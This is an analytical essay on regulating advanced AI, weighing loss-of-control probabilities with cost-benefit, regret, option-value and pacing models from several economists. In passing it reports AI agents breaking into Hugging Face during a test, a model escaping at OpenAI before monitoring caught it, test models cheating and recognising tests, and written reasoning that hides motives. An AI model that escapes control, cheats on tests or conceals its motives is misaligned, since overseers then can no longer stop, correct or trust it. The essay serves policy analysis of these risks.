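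Even developers have a limited view of their own models. They increasingly rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives, The Next Web reported. Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that tools for translating this activity into text now form the basis of monitors the company uses on its products, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This admission is more credible because Anthropic would benefit from claiming the opposite. It would therefore be premature for a law to accept such monitors as sufficient proof of control.

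### Expert probabilities and the case for normal technology

This evidence doesn't yield a probability that people will permanently lose control of AI, so experts have to use judgment. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario "AI 2027", gives 75% as an illustrative chance that AI takes over if companies develop it at full speed. With no past takeovers to draw on, the group bases this figure on judgments about how fast AI will improve, whether very capable systems will have goals that conflict with people's, and whether anyone could stop them. In November 2026 the group forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

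To reach 75% by this route, a person must be confident of every step. Suppose a takeover requires four things: rapid progress, conflicting goals, failed safeguards and failed recovery. If each is equally likely once the earlier ones have happened, each must have a probability of about 93%, because 0.93⁴ is about 0.75. At 50% each, the total is only about 6%. This method can make the total too low, though, because a takeover might happen in several ways and people tend to underestimate how much one failure raises the chance of the next.

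Surveys give lower numbers but have their own problems. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Small changes in wording evidently affect the answers, and expertise in building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society.

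The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can calculate the risk of a house fire from many earlier fires, but AI takeover has no comparable set of past cases and no established theory from which to derive a probability. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. A new AI method has to become a useful product, and then organizations have to change how they work before they benefit from it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them. Hospitals, banks and other places where mistakes can do serious harm adopt new technology especially slowly, which gives regulators time to find problems.

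Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people let it have. Even if a model's goals are wrong, people can restrict its permissions, monitor and audit it, and build in ways to shut it down. OpenAI's experience partly supports this view. Ordinary measures such as these greatly reduced dangerous behavior in later tests, and the company caught September's escape within minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor think strict limits on building AI could do harm by concentrating it in a few companies, and that governments should invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from failures.

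The attack on Hugging Face weakens part of this argument. The agents came from a research model that no customer had adopted, so the slow spread of AI through the economy did not protect Hugging Face. Slow adoption protects people from AI that fails in its assigned job, but not from AI that breaks into systems whose owners never chose to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that better isolation and monitoring are still the remedy, and that one break-in is far from a takeover. The remaining disagreement is whether those defenses would work against systems much more capable than the people running them.

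The same evidence can leave the two sides about as far apart as before. Suppose an incident like July's is twice as likely in a world heading for permanent loss of control as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, someone who had put the chance of permanent loss at 10% should raise it to about 18%, and someone who had put it at 75% should raise it to about 86%. More observations would bring them closer only if the two views led to clearly different predictions. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would lose support if serious escapes became more frequent despite better safeguards, and the AI Futures Project's would lose support if developers kept stopping escapes quickly as models improved.

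The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, is a guide to where specialists agree. It concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a catastrophic loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. Its contributors disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. The report's warning about tests still holds, but its description of current systems is out of date because it came out in February, before the summer's incidents.

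A legislator does not have to choose between 6% and 75%. Temporary loss of control has already happened several times in laboratories and test centers, and the legislator should expect more of it. Public authorities already depend on companies' consent for important information. Only the chance of a permanent loss of control is still almost entirely a matter of judgment, and the legislator should test any decision that depends on it against a wide range of probabilities.

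| Evidence | Which loss of oversight? | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| July attack on Hugging Face | People can't correct or stop an AI system | Strong for a temporary loss in a laboratory, weak for a permanent one |
| AISI's test incident and replays | People can't correct or stop an AI system | Strong that a model may do what it calls harmful, weaker on how often this happens in normal use |
| OpenAI's September escape and pause | People can't correct or stop an AI system | Moderate evidence that monitoring can work when isolation fails |
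| Gray Swan's cheating rates | People can't correct or stop an AI system | Good for comparing models, weak for predicting catastrophe |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Public authorities can't see or influence developers | Strong on dependence on consent, moderate on the speed of research |
| Anthropic's statement on its monitors | People can't correct or stop an AI system | Fairly strong, since it runs against the company's interest |
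| The 75% figure and expert surveys | People can't correct or stop an AI system, permanently | Weak as numbers, useful for testing a decision |
| The normal-technology argument | People can't correct or stop an AI system | Moderate for AI that organizations adopt, weak for accidents inside a developer |

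## Comparing the two costs

The burden of a strict rule is usually financial, while the benefit is a lower chance of a disaster. Economists compare the two by putting a monetary value on the disaster and multiplying it by the reduction in its chance. This method works well for road safety, where governments have decades of accident records, but for AI the result depends on moral choices and on probabilities that nobody can measure.

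### The break-even probability

Suppose a rule costs C dollars a year and lowers the yearly chance of a loss of L dollars by Δp. Its expected benefit is Δp × L, so it is worth having if

Δp × L > C, or Δp > C / L

The fraction C / L is the break-even probability, the smallest reduction in the chance of a harm that makes a rule worth its cost. Take a rule that costs $10 billion a year and a catastrophe valued at $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year:

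$10 billion / $100 trillion = 0.0001 = 0.01% a year

The rule's benefits at least equal its burden if it prevents, on average, one or more such catastrophes every 10,000 years. If it would prevent one catastrophe in ten, the risk without it must be at least 0.1% a year to meet that threshold.

Both costs are highly uncertain. A disaster that the economy recovers from might cost $1 trillion. At the other extreme, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would count as a loss of $3,400 trillion, based on the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use when they set safety policy. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, explains where such values come from. If people will pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, the implied value of a life is $10 million.

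| Yearly cost of the rule | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion | Loss of $3,400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0003% |
| $100 billion | 10% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

The break-even probability depends mainly on how the loss is valued. A tenfold error in either the cost of a rule or the value of the loss changes the probability tenfold, but an economist can probably estimate the cost of a particular rule to within a factor of ten, while the value of the loss varies more than a thousandfold depending on what people choose to count.

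Whose lives a government counts is largely a moral choice. If a country with a fifth of America's population counts only its own citizens, it needs a reduction in risk five times as large to justify the same spending. Counting future generations makes the loss far larger, unless the government discounts the future as economists usually do. Leigh points out that a discount rate of 5% makes one life today worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now, which few people would accept.

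The hardest number to find is the rule's actual effect on the danger, which the legislator has to compare with the break-even probability. No experiment could determine whether a 45-day testing period lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.01% or by 0.001%. Yet if the rule costs $10 billion and a catastrophe would cause a $100 trillion loss, only the larger reduction would justify the rule.

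### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

A fixed dollar value for the loss also hides a difficulty. AI might make people much richer, and an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model around this fact. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, assumes that people can use advanced AI for T years. Each year consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services, grows at rate g, and humanity runs a risk δ of extinction:

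consumption after T years = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance of surviving T years = e^(−δT)

Here c₀ is consumption today. It makes sense to continue as long as the yearly growth is worth more than the yearly risk:

g > δ × v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, a person gets from consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. So v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000.

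Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and tries yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%. He calls the risk figures "completely made up". At 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, which is more than 6, so people should use the AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth 10 years of consumption. How long that takes depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value:

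| γ | Years of using the AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so enormous wealth can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has a ceiling. On the scale Jones uses, an average American's life today scores 6 and a life with infinite consumption scores 7, so even infinite consumption would not justify a large risk of extinction.

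At a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, and the best policy is to stop using AI immediately, whatever the value of γ. If γ is 1, doubling the yearly risk, which is a made-up number, therefore changes the best policy from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when people adopt the technology. The largest acceptable risk is

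δ\* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

Welfare here means everyone's wellbeing added up over time, with some discounting. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, the acceptable risk is 35% when γ is almost 1, 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the acceptable risk when γ is 2 would rise only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because people are already near the ceiling on wellbeing and ordinary growth would bring them closer anyway.

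Longer lives change the result much more than greater wealth does. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% for a γ of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for a γ of 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and someone who wants to live longer can weigh the chance of dying in a catastrophe directly against the chance of dying from cancer.

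By the same comparison, if an AI that could halve the death rate arrived 45 days late, about 0.06% of the population would die during the delay who would otherwise have lived longer (0.5% × 45/365). A testing period that caused this delay would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by about 0.06 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost. This overstates the burden of a real testing rule, since few models would bring a medical advance on that scale and hospitals would take years to use it. But it shows why a legislator should count lost medical progress separately from lost income.

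Jones assumes that a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, because it also prevents future generations from existing. They would accept less risk than his figures suggest. The model also leaves out safety research, which could reduce the danger enough to make waiting worthwhile.

### How much to spend on safety

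*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes the development of AI as given and looks for the best level of spending on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. Spending that removed the whole risk would therefore be worth 5–10% of income a year for 10 to 20 years.

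Since it probably wouldn't, the best share of income to spend, s, depends on three things:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption per person, or about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product of the three is 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of their income on safety.

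Jones then assumed that spending has diminishing returns. In his main case, the risk over ten years is 1%, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. Giving future generations modest weight raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP a year.

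He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, the first dollar spent on safety brings about three dollars of expected benefit. If spending were a fifth as effective, it would bring only 60 cents, and the best choice would be to spend nothing.

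Jones compares his figures with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a death rate of about 0.3%. He concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

These results support research and testing more directly than they support regulation. A legislator can treat a rule's burden as spending on safety only to the extent that the rule makes people safer. Token human review, for example, adds burden but barely reduces the risk, however large that risk is.

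### The economics of "p(doom)"

AI researchers use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper that first circulated in 2025, break it into four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The first probability, p₁, is the chance that people develop AI that can do all economically valuable work. If they do, p₂ is the chance that the AI takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ is the chance that its goals then conflict with human wellbeing. If its goals are good at first, p₄ is the chance that people can't correct them when they later go wrong. Setting each probability at 50% gives a p(doom) of 19%.

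Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much risk a hypothetical planner who wants the best for humanity would tolerate. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, people discount the future by 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The planner would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If γ is 1, the limit is 45%.

The 0.28% figure for tolerable risk depends on an unusual assumption about how good life is today. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive. Their published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean an American could survive on roughly a dollar a year. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's 6 in the same calculation raises the tolerable risk to about 16%. The 0.28% is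 therefore a poor guide to policy, although 16% is still below many of the p(doom) estimates the paper collects.

Their other main result is that, even with a γ of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Consumption growing at 30% a year increases eightfold in seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it only delays reaching each level of consumption by seven years. But the result also assumes that this growth continues forever and that money can remove the danger completely.

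Growiec and Prettner acknowledge several limits. Their formula uses one number, γ, for both people's dislike of risk and their willingness to wait for consumption, although a person can have one without the other. They choose the growth and discount rates in advance and hold them constant. They also note that a few political leaders and company heads, who may be unusually willing to take risks, will probably make the real decision. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Jones's simulations support more spending in most cases, though on a much smaller scale.

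### Objections to these calculations

Critics object that a precise formula makes guesses look more reliable than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about estimates of AI risk apply to every δ and p above. Leigh shares some of those doubts but thinks abandoning cost-benefit analysis would leave governments without a disciplined way to consider the size of the loss.

The break-even calculation partly answers the objection, because some decisions stay the same across a wide range of guesses about probability. If reporting rules cost the whole industry $300 million a year, they need to lower the yearly chance of a $100 trillion loss by only 0.0003%. Most people who think AI could cause a catastrophe at all would expect good reporting to achieve that. The guesses matter most for expensive rules. A rule that ended the AI boom, at a cost of about $200 billion a year, would need to lower the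 yearly chance by 0.2%. Someone who puts the total danger at 5% over 50 years, or about 0.1% a year, should reject that rule even if it would make AI perfectly safe, while someone who expects a 75% chance of takeover within a few years should accept it.

A second objection is that a large enough loss can justify anything. If a legislator values humanity's whole future at a billion times $100 trillion, a $10 billion rule is worth having even if it lowers the risk by one part in ten trillion. Shulman and Thornley take this problem seriously in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, although they want governments to do more to prevent catastrophes. They argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on the value of all future generations, because that would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They rely instead on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already supports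 spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad describes another reply. Thorstad argues that if the risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so. If humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction every century, for example, it could expect to last only about five centuries. Preventing one catastrophe would then save only a fairly short future, unless the danger later fell.

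Opponents of strict rules sometimes use similar reasoning. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. They argue that even a 5% chance of making the arrival of very powerful AI go better would justify the spending a thousand times over. But supporters of nearly any AI policy could claim a 5% chance of doing some good. A legislator can guard against this by setting a finite value on the loss, asking how the measure would prevent it, and checking whether the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere, such as in preparing for pandemics.

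Winter and Bullock point out that AI might avert catastrophes as well as cause them, partly because a richer society may be more able and willing to protect itself. The break-even calculation can include this if Δp stands for the net change in the chance of catastrophe from all causes. Suppose a rule lowers the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points but slows work on vaccines enough to raise the chance of an equally bad pandemic by 0.015 points. The net reduction is 0.005 points, which is too small to justify a $10 billion rule that seemed worthwhile when only AI risk was counted.

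Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could also make those other dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a deadly virus. They think AI that people can't correct poses a far greater danger than the other risks AI might reduce. The strength of Winter and Bullock's argument also depends on the rule, because a ban could prevent the benefits altogether, while a short wait postpones them.

Adding up the costs and benefits also hides who gains and who loses. Developers bear only part of the harm they cause, and Leigh notes that the risk extends to other countries and later generations. The usual defense of cost-benefit analysis, that the winners could compensate the losers, fails here because nobody could do so after an extinction.

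People also differ in how much risk they would accept. In Jones's first model with a γ of 2, a person with average consumption would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth. Someone with half the average would accept up to 4%, and someone with twice the average only 0.8%. Poor people might therefore reasonably want faster development than rich people. But this assumes they share in the growth. If most of the gains went to shareholders, poor people would face the same risk with very little benefit.

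### Minimizing the worst regret

Some decision theorists avoid probabilities by looking at regret, the difference between the result of a choice and the best result that was possible in the circumstances. The method, called minimax regret, is to list the circumstances that might arise, find the largest regret each choice could bring, and pick the choice for which that figure is smallest. The $10 billion rule and the $100 trillion catastrophe give these regrets:

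| What turns out to be true | Regret if the government adopts the rule | Regret if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe would happen either way | $10 billion | None |
| The rule would prevent a catastrophe | None | $99.99 trillion |
| A catastrophe would happen either way | $10 billion | None |

Under minimax regret, the government should adopt the rule, because the worst regret from adopting it is $10 billion and the worst from rejecting it is almost $100 trillion. The break-even method gives the same result if the rule lowers the yearly risk of a catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. If the reduction is only one in a million, the expected benefit is $100 million a year, which is too little to justify the rule under the break-even method. Minimax regret still favors the rule because it doesn't take the probability of a catastrophe into account.

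Taken literally, the method would favor a rule costing almost $50 trillion a year, half the loss it might prevent. The strong precautionary principle has the same fault. But adding one more possibility can reverse the result. If the rule might block an AI system that would have prevented a $100 trillion pandemic, the worst regret from adopting the rule becomes $100.01 trillion, slightly more than the $99.99 trillion from rejecting it, so the method would favor rejecting the rule. Deciding whether that possibility is realistic enough to include requires a judgment about probability.

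Minimax regret is most useful when a government can list the serious possibilities with some confidence but can't say how likely each one is. It works poorly when each side can add a speculative catastrophe to the list. A legislator who gets different answers from the two methods can at least identify the reason, which is usually a large loss that the regulation has only a tiny chance of preventing.

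An analysis can also leave the two costs on separate scales. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) modeled a policy of doing safety research before developing more capable AI. In one scenario, the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not convert either figure into the other, so readers can judge the tradeoff without accepting a price for human survival. They still have to trust the inputs, since the 75% is an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project.

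## Deciding when to regulate

A rule whose benefits outweigh its burden can still come at the wrong time. A legislator can act now, wait for more evidence, or prepare while waiting. Waiting does little harm if people can undo whatever goes wrong in the meantime, but with AI they may not be able to. Acting early does little harm if lawmakers can easily repeal a rule that proves unnecessary, which is also uncertain.

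### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later with better information "option value". Suppose a new kind of AI brings $10 billion of benefits in each of two periods if the government allows its use. There is a 20% chance that it also does $40 billion of damage in each period, and the government finds out whether it does after the first period. The expected gain from one period of use is $2 billion (10 − 0.2 × 40), so a government that had to make one permanent decision at the start would allow it.

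A government that can change its mind should also consider what it will be able to undo. The totals below cover both periods, in billions of dollars:

| First decision | If the AI is safe (80%) | If it is harmful (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it, and withdraw it if harmful | +20 | −30 | +10 |
| Allow it, with no way to withdraw it | +20 | −60 | +4 |
| Restrict it, and repeal the rule if the AI is safe | +10 | 0 | +8 |
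| Restrict it, with an even chance of repeal | +5 | 0 | +4 |
| Restrict it, and never repeal the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In any single period, this AI's expected benefits exceed its expected harms. The government should allow it at first if it can withdraw the AI should it prove harmful. If it can't, it should restrict the AI until it knows more. But restricting first loses its advantage if the rule has only an even chance of repeal. A government should therefore be more willing to restrict AI when the harm would be permanent, and less willing when its rules tend to stay in force after they are no longer needed.

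American law tends to stay in force. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023, and they warn that regulatory systems are "stickier" than people expect. This slowness makes rules hard to repeal, but it is also a reason to start regulating early, because Congress will struggle to pass new rules in an emergency.

The table assumes that the government learns the truth whether or not anyone uses the AI. Economists who model when to regulate AI reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about this.

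### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about AI's risks simply as time passes. In their model, AI raises growth in every sector that adopts it, but it may turn out to have harmful uses across the economy. If that disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted AI can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. The working paper's example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and such a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8%.

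The best policy in this model is to adopt AI slowly and speed up as confidence grows. In the example, half of the sectors using AI can't switch back after a disaster, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if AI raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if AI raises it to 3.8%. The more capable AI should spread more slowly because it also does more damage when people misuse it, and because rapid growth puts so much of the benefit in the distant future that a delay at the start gives up little by comparison.

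Companies left to themselves would adopt AI faster than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would ideally tax each sector's use of AI according to the harm it might do to others. If officials know too little to set such taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and letting the other sectors decide for themselves whether to use it.

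In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a draft of an article published in 2025, Gans (2024) objects that some harms appear only when people use the technology. For example, AI may discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but over time it may also give them new ways to learn. A laboratory test can't show how schools and students will adapt. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm rises with the share of possible users who adopt AI, so a government that bans AI learns nothing about its harms from the ban.

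In the example above, the best choice changes if the government can't withdraw the AI. Restricting it at first is then worth only $2 billion, because the government enters the second period knowing no more than before. Allowing everyone to use it is worth $4 billion. The best choice is to let about two-thirds of possible users have it, which is worth about $4.7 billion, because this reveals much of what the government needs to know and limits the permanent damage.

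If the government can withdraw the AI, it should let everyone try it, even if the chance of harm is as high as 40%. If it could not learn from the trial, the limit would be 25%. Gans concludes that a government worried about AI may have reason to speed up its adoption to find out whether the worry is justified.

Each assumption is reasonable for different harms. Governments can learn how AI affects education and employment only by watching schools and employers use it, which favors allowing use. Closed tests can reveal much more about hacking, biological weapons and models that resist correction. For instance, OpenAI learned a lot from the July 2026 test in which agents attacked Hugging Face, without releasing the model behind most of the attack. A rule that delays release would therefore still allow much of this learning. But tests are an imperfect substitute for use because models increasingly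 recognize when they are being tested, and the July test was less closed than OpenAI believed.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both by use and by waiting. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology at each date, and nobody can scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society would be, because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how much risk it will accept.

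Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology by each date if it were in charge, then forbids the company to go further. It raises the limit faster or slower as evidence comes in. Below the limit, the company pays no tax and can do as it likes.

They prove that no other system of taxes and limits gives society a better result in the worst case. Under the speed limit, society does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the company using only what the regulator knows. The limit stops the company from going faster than the regulator would. If the company goes slower, it does so because of what it has learned or may soon learn. Since the company likes risk more than society does, society would also benefit from that caution.

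Among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. That matters because a company might ignore a threat it expects the regulator to drop. In practice, the regulator would need the power to change the limit quickly. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not allow that, since Congress would have to approve each new definition of the models the bill covers.

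The proof does not show where a regulator should set the limit, and a policy that is best in the worst case may be too cautious on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo also model only one company and assume that the regulator can measure how far it has gone. They do not call for immediate restrictions. They think that the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months looks premature in hindsight, because later systems did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. They wrote this a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The absence of harm is also weak evidence that the letter was wrong, because a precaution can be worth taking even if the harm it guards against never happens.

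### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

Gan asks how much a regulator could promise if it slowed AI down. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Proposals for pacing usually include two promises, to cap the danger and to limit the delay so that a rival country can't take the lead. Whether a regulator can keep both depends on how much a month of research improves safety, which nobody has measured.

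Gan expresses the danger as a hazard, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened yet. Here a catastrophe means that people permanently lose control of AI. To turn monthly hazards into a total probability, add them up to get H and then calculate:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a total chance of catastrophe of about 11%. The chance is slightly less than 12% because a catastrophe that has already happened can't happen again. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

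Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The monthly risk of catastrophe is capped at about 4.9% for the three leading companies combined, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The risk can be far below this cap, and it needs to be. Although the monthly limit sounds strict, staying at it for 30 months, the full timeline plus the maximum delay, would give a 77% chance of catastrophe.

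Without any safety research, just running the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months in the scenario, for a total of about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, counting the original 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay. So if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the danger ceiling and the limit on delay.

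Even 57% may not be enough, because companies also need computing power to develop the AI. Gan's solution is for companies to spend the first year putting all their computing power into safety research and building no stronger AI. They then follow the development schedule they would have followed at full speed, one year late. Since their computing power has quadrupled by then, development needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, leaving the rest for safety research. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether any plan would work.

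| Policy | Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's assumption | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then development with all spare computing power on safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same plan | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Seven and a half months of safety research, then development with 40% of computing power on safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

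The less burdensome plan in the last row is safe only if the regulator can rule out a productivity below 100%. Evidence about how well safety research works is therefore valuable, since it would let the regulator impose a lighter burden.

Under that plan, customers get no service at all for 30 months. The loss is still just 13% because AI becomes so much more useful over time that the first two years provide only about 7% of the five-year value. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, the loss would be 43%.

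Slowing down also fails to help if the extra time produces no useful research. Some of the danger comes from training a stronger model, and some from continuing to run the current one. A pause stops the training but leaves the current model running. In one version of the scenario, a rule that cuts the share of computing power used to improve AI raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because each dangerous model stays in use longer.

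In this scenario, a regulator has good reason to start early. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling only after 13 months, and three-quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months. A government that waited until the hazard passed the ceiling would have less than five months left. Gan also considers a reason to wait, since researchers may learn more from stronger models. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, while half of what researchers learned at the start stops being useful, the best time for a 12-month pause is about nine months in. Pausing then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause, so the gain from perfect timing is small.

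All of these figures rest on judgments, as Gan acknowledges. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the rival's 12 months come from the AI Futures Project. So does the belief that a system of outside safety reviews would cut the risk to 40%. Gan used that belief to work out how productive safety research is, so the finding that research can greatly reduce the danger partly restates it. The scenario also leaves out catastrophes that happen after its end, and it assumes that companies obey the rules.

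The 57% and 69% requirements are more robust than the 8% figure because they stay the same whether the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5%, provided the ceiling falls in proportion. A regulator who doesn't accept the numbers can still use the method by asking how much safer the final system must become, how fast research can achieve that, and how much time is available.

### Preparing to act

With "radical optionality," Winter and Bullock try to avoid choosing between acting and waiting. They want governments to start building the ability to regulate now, but to hold back restrictive rules until they are clearly needed. Preparation takes years, so a government that begins only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

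The two-period example can include this choice. Suppose that spending $0.5 billion on preparation gives the government a 50% chance of withdrawing a harmful AI that it otherwise couldn't withdraw. Allowing the AI is then worth $6.5 billion instead of $4 billion. Restricting it first would be better only if the government had more than about an 81% chance of repealing an unnecessary rule.

Governments have a lot of preparation to do. Winter and Bullock report that Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and they consider even the British funding far too little. Private companies can pay AI experts many times a government salary. Winter and Bullock suggest, among other measures, a reserve corps of outside specialists whom the American government could call on in an emergency.

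Critics worry that officials with new powers will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. For the same reason, they leave wider emergency powers out of their program. They cite a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to use powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in contract talks. But they admit that a government might need those wider powers in a real emergency. Their program would therefore do more to help public authorities see what developers are doing than to help anyone stop a dangerous system.

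Radical optionality also doesn't specify when to move from preparation to restriction. In The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser compare waiting until AI's problems are fully understood to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They point out that a government that does nothing has still made a decision, because the technology keeps changing society. The objection to waiting is even stronger when the harm is permanent, since proof might come only when cleanup is no longer possible.

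In 2025, Anthropic supported disclosure laws, which Amodei expected to supply evidence for better-targeted laws later. By June 2026 he had decided that the time had come for stricter rules, and he called for binding tests. He worried that policymakers' first steps were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. By September, according to Gan, he was also arguing for pacing.

He did not seek detailed rules earlier partly because of Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy. He says that when the company wrote a fixed list of requirements for future models, unimportant ones were likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than Congress can amend a law. The account is plausible, but it also suits a developer to say that binding rules would have been a mistake until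 recently. Starting with disclosure made sense because it cost little and produced information, but it did not shorten the time Congress needs for the next step. Congress was still debating binding tests in December 2026.

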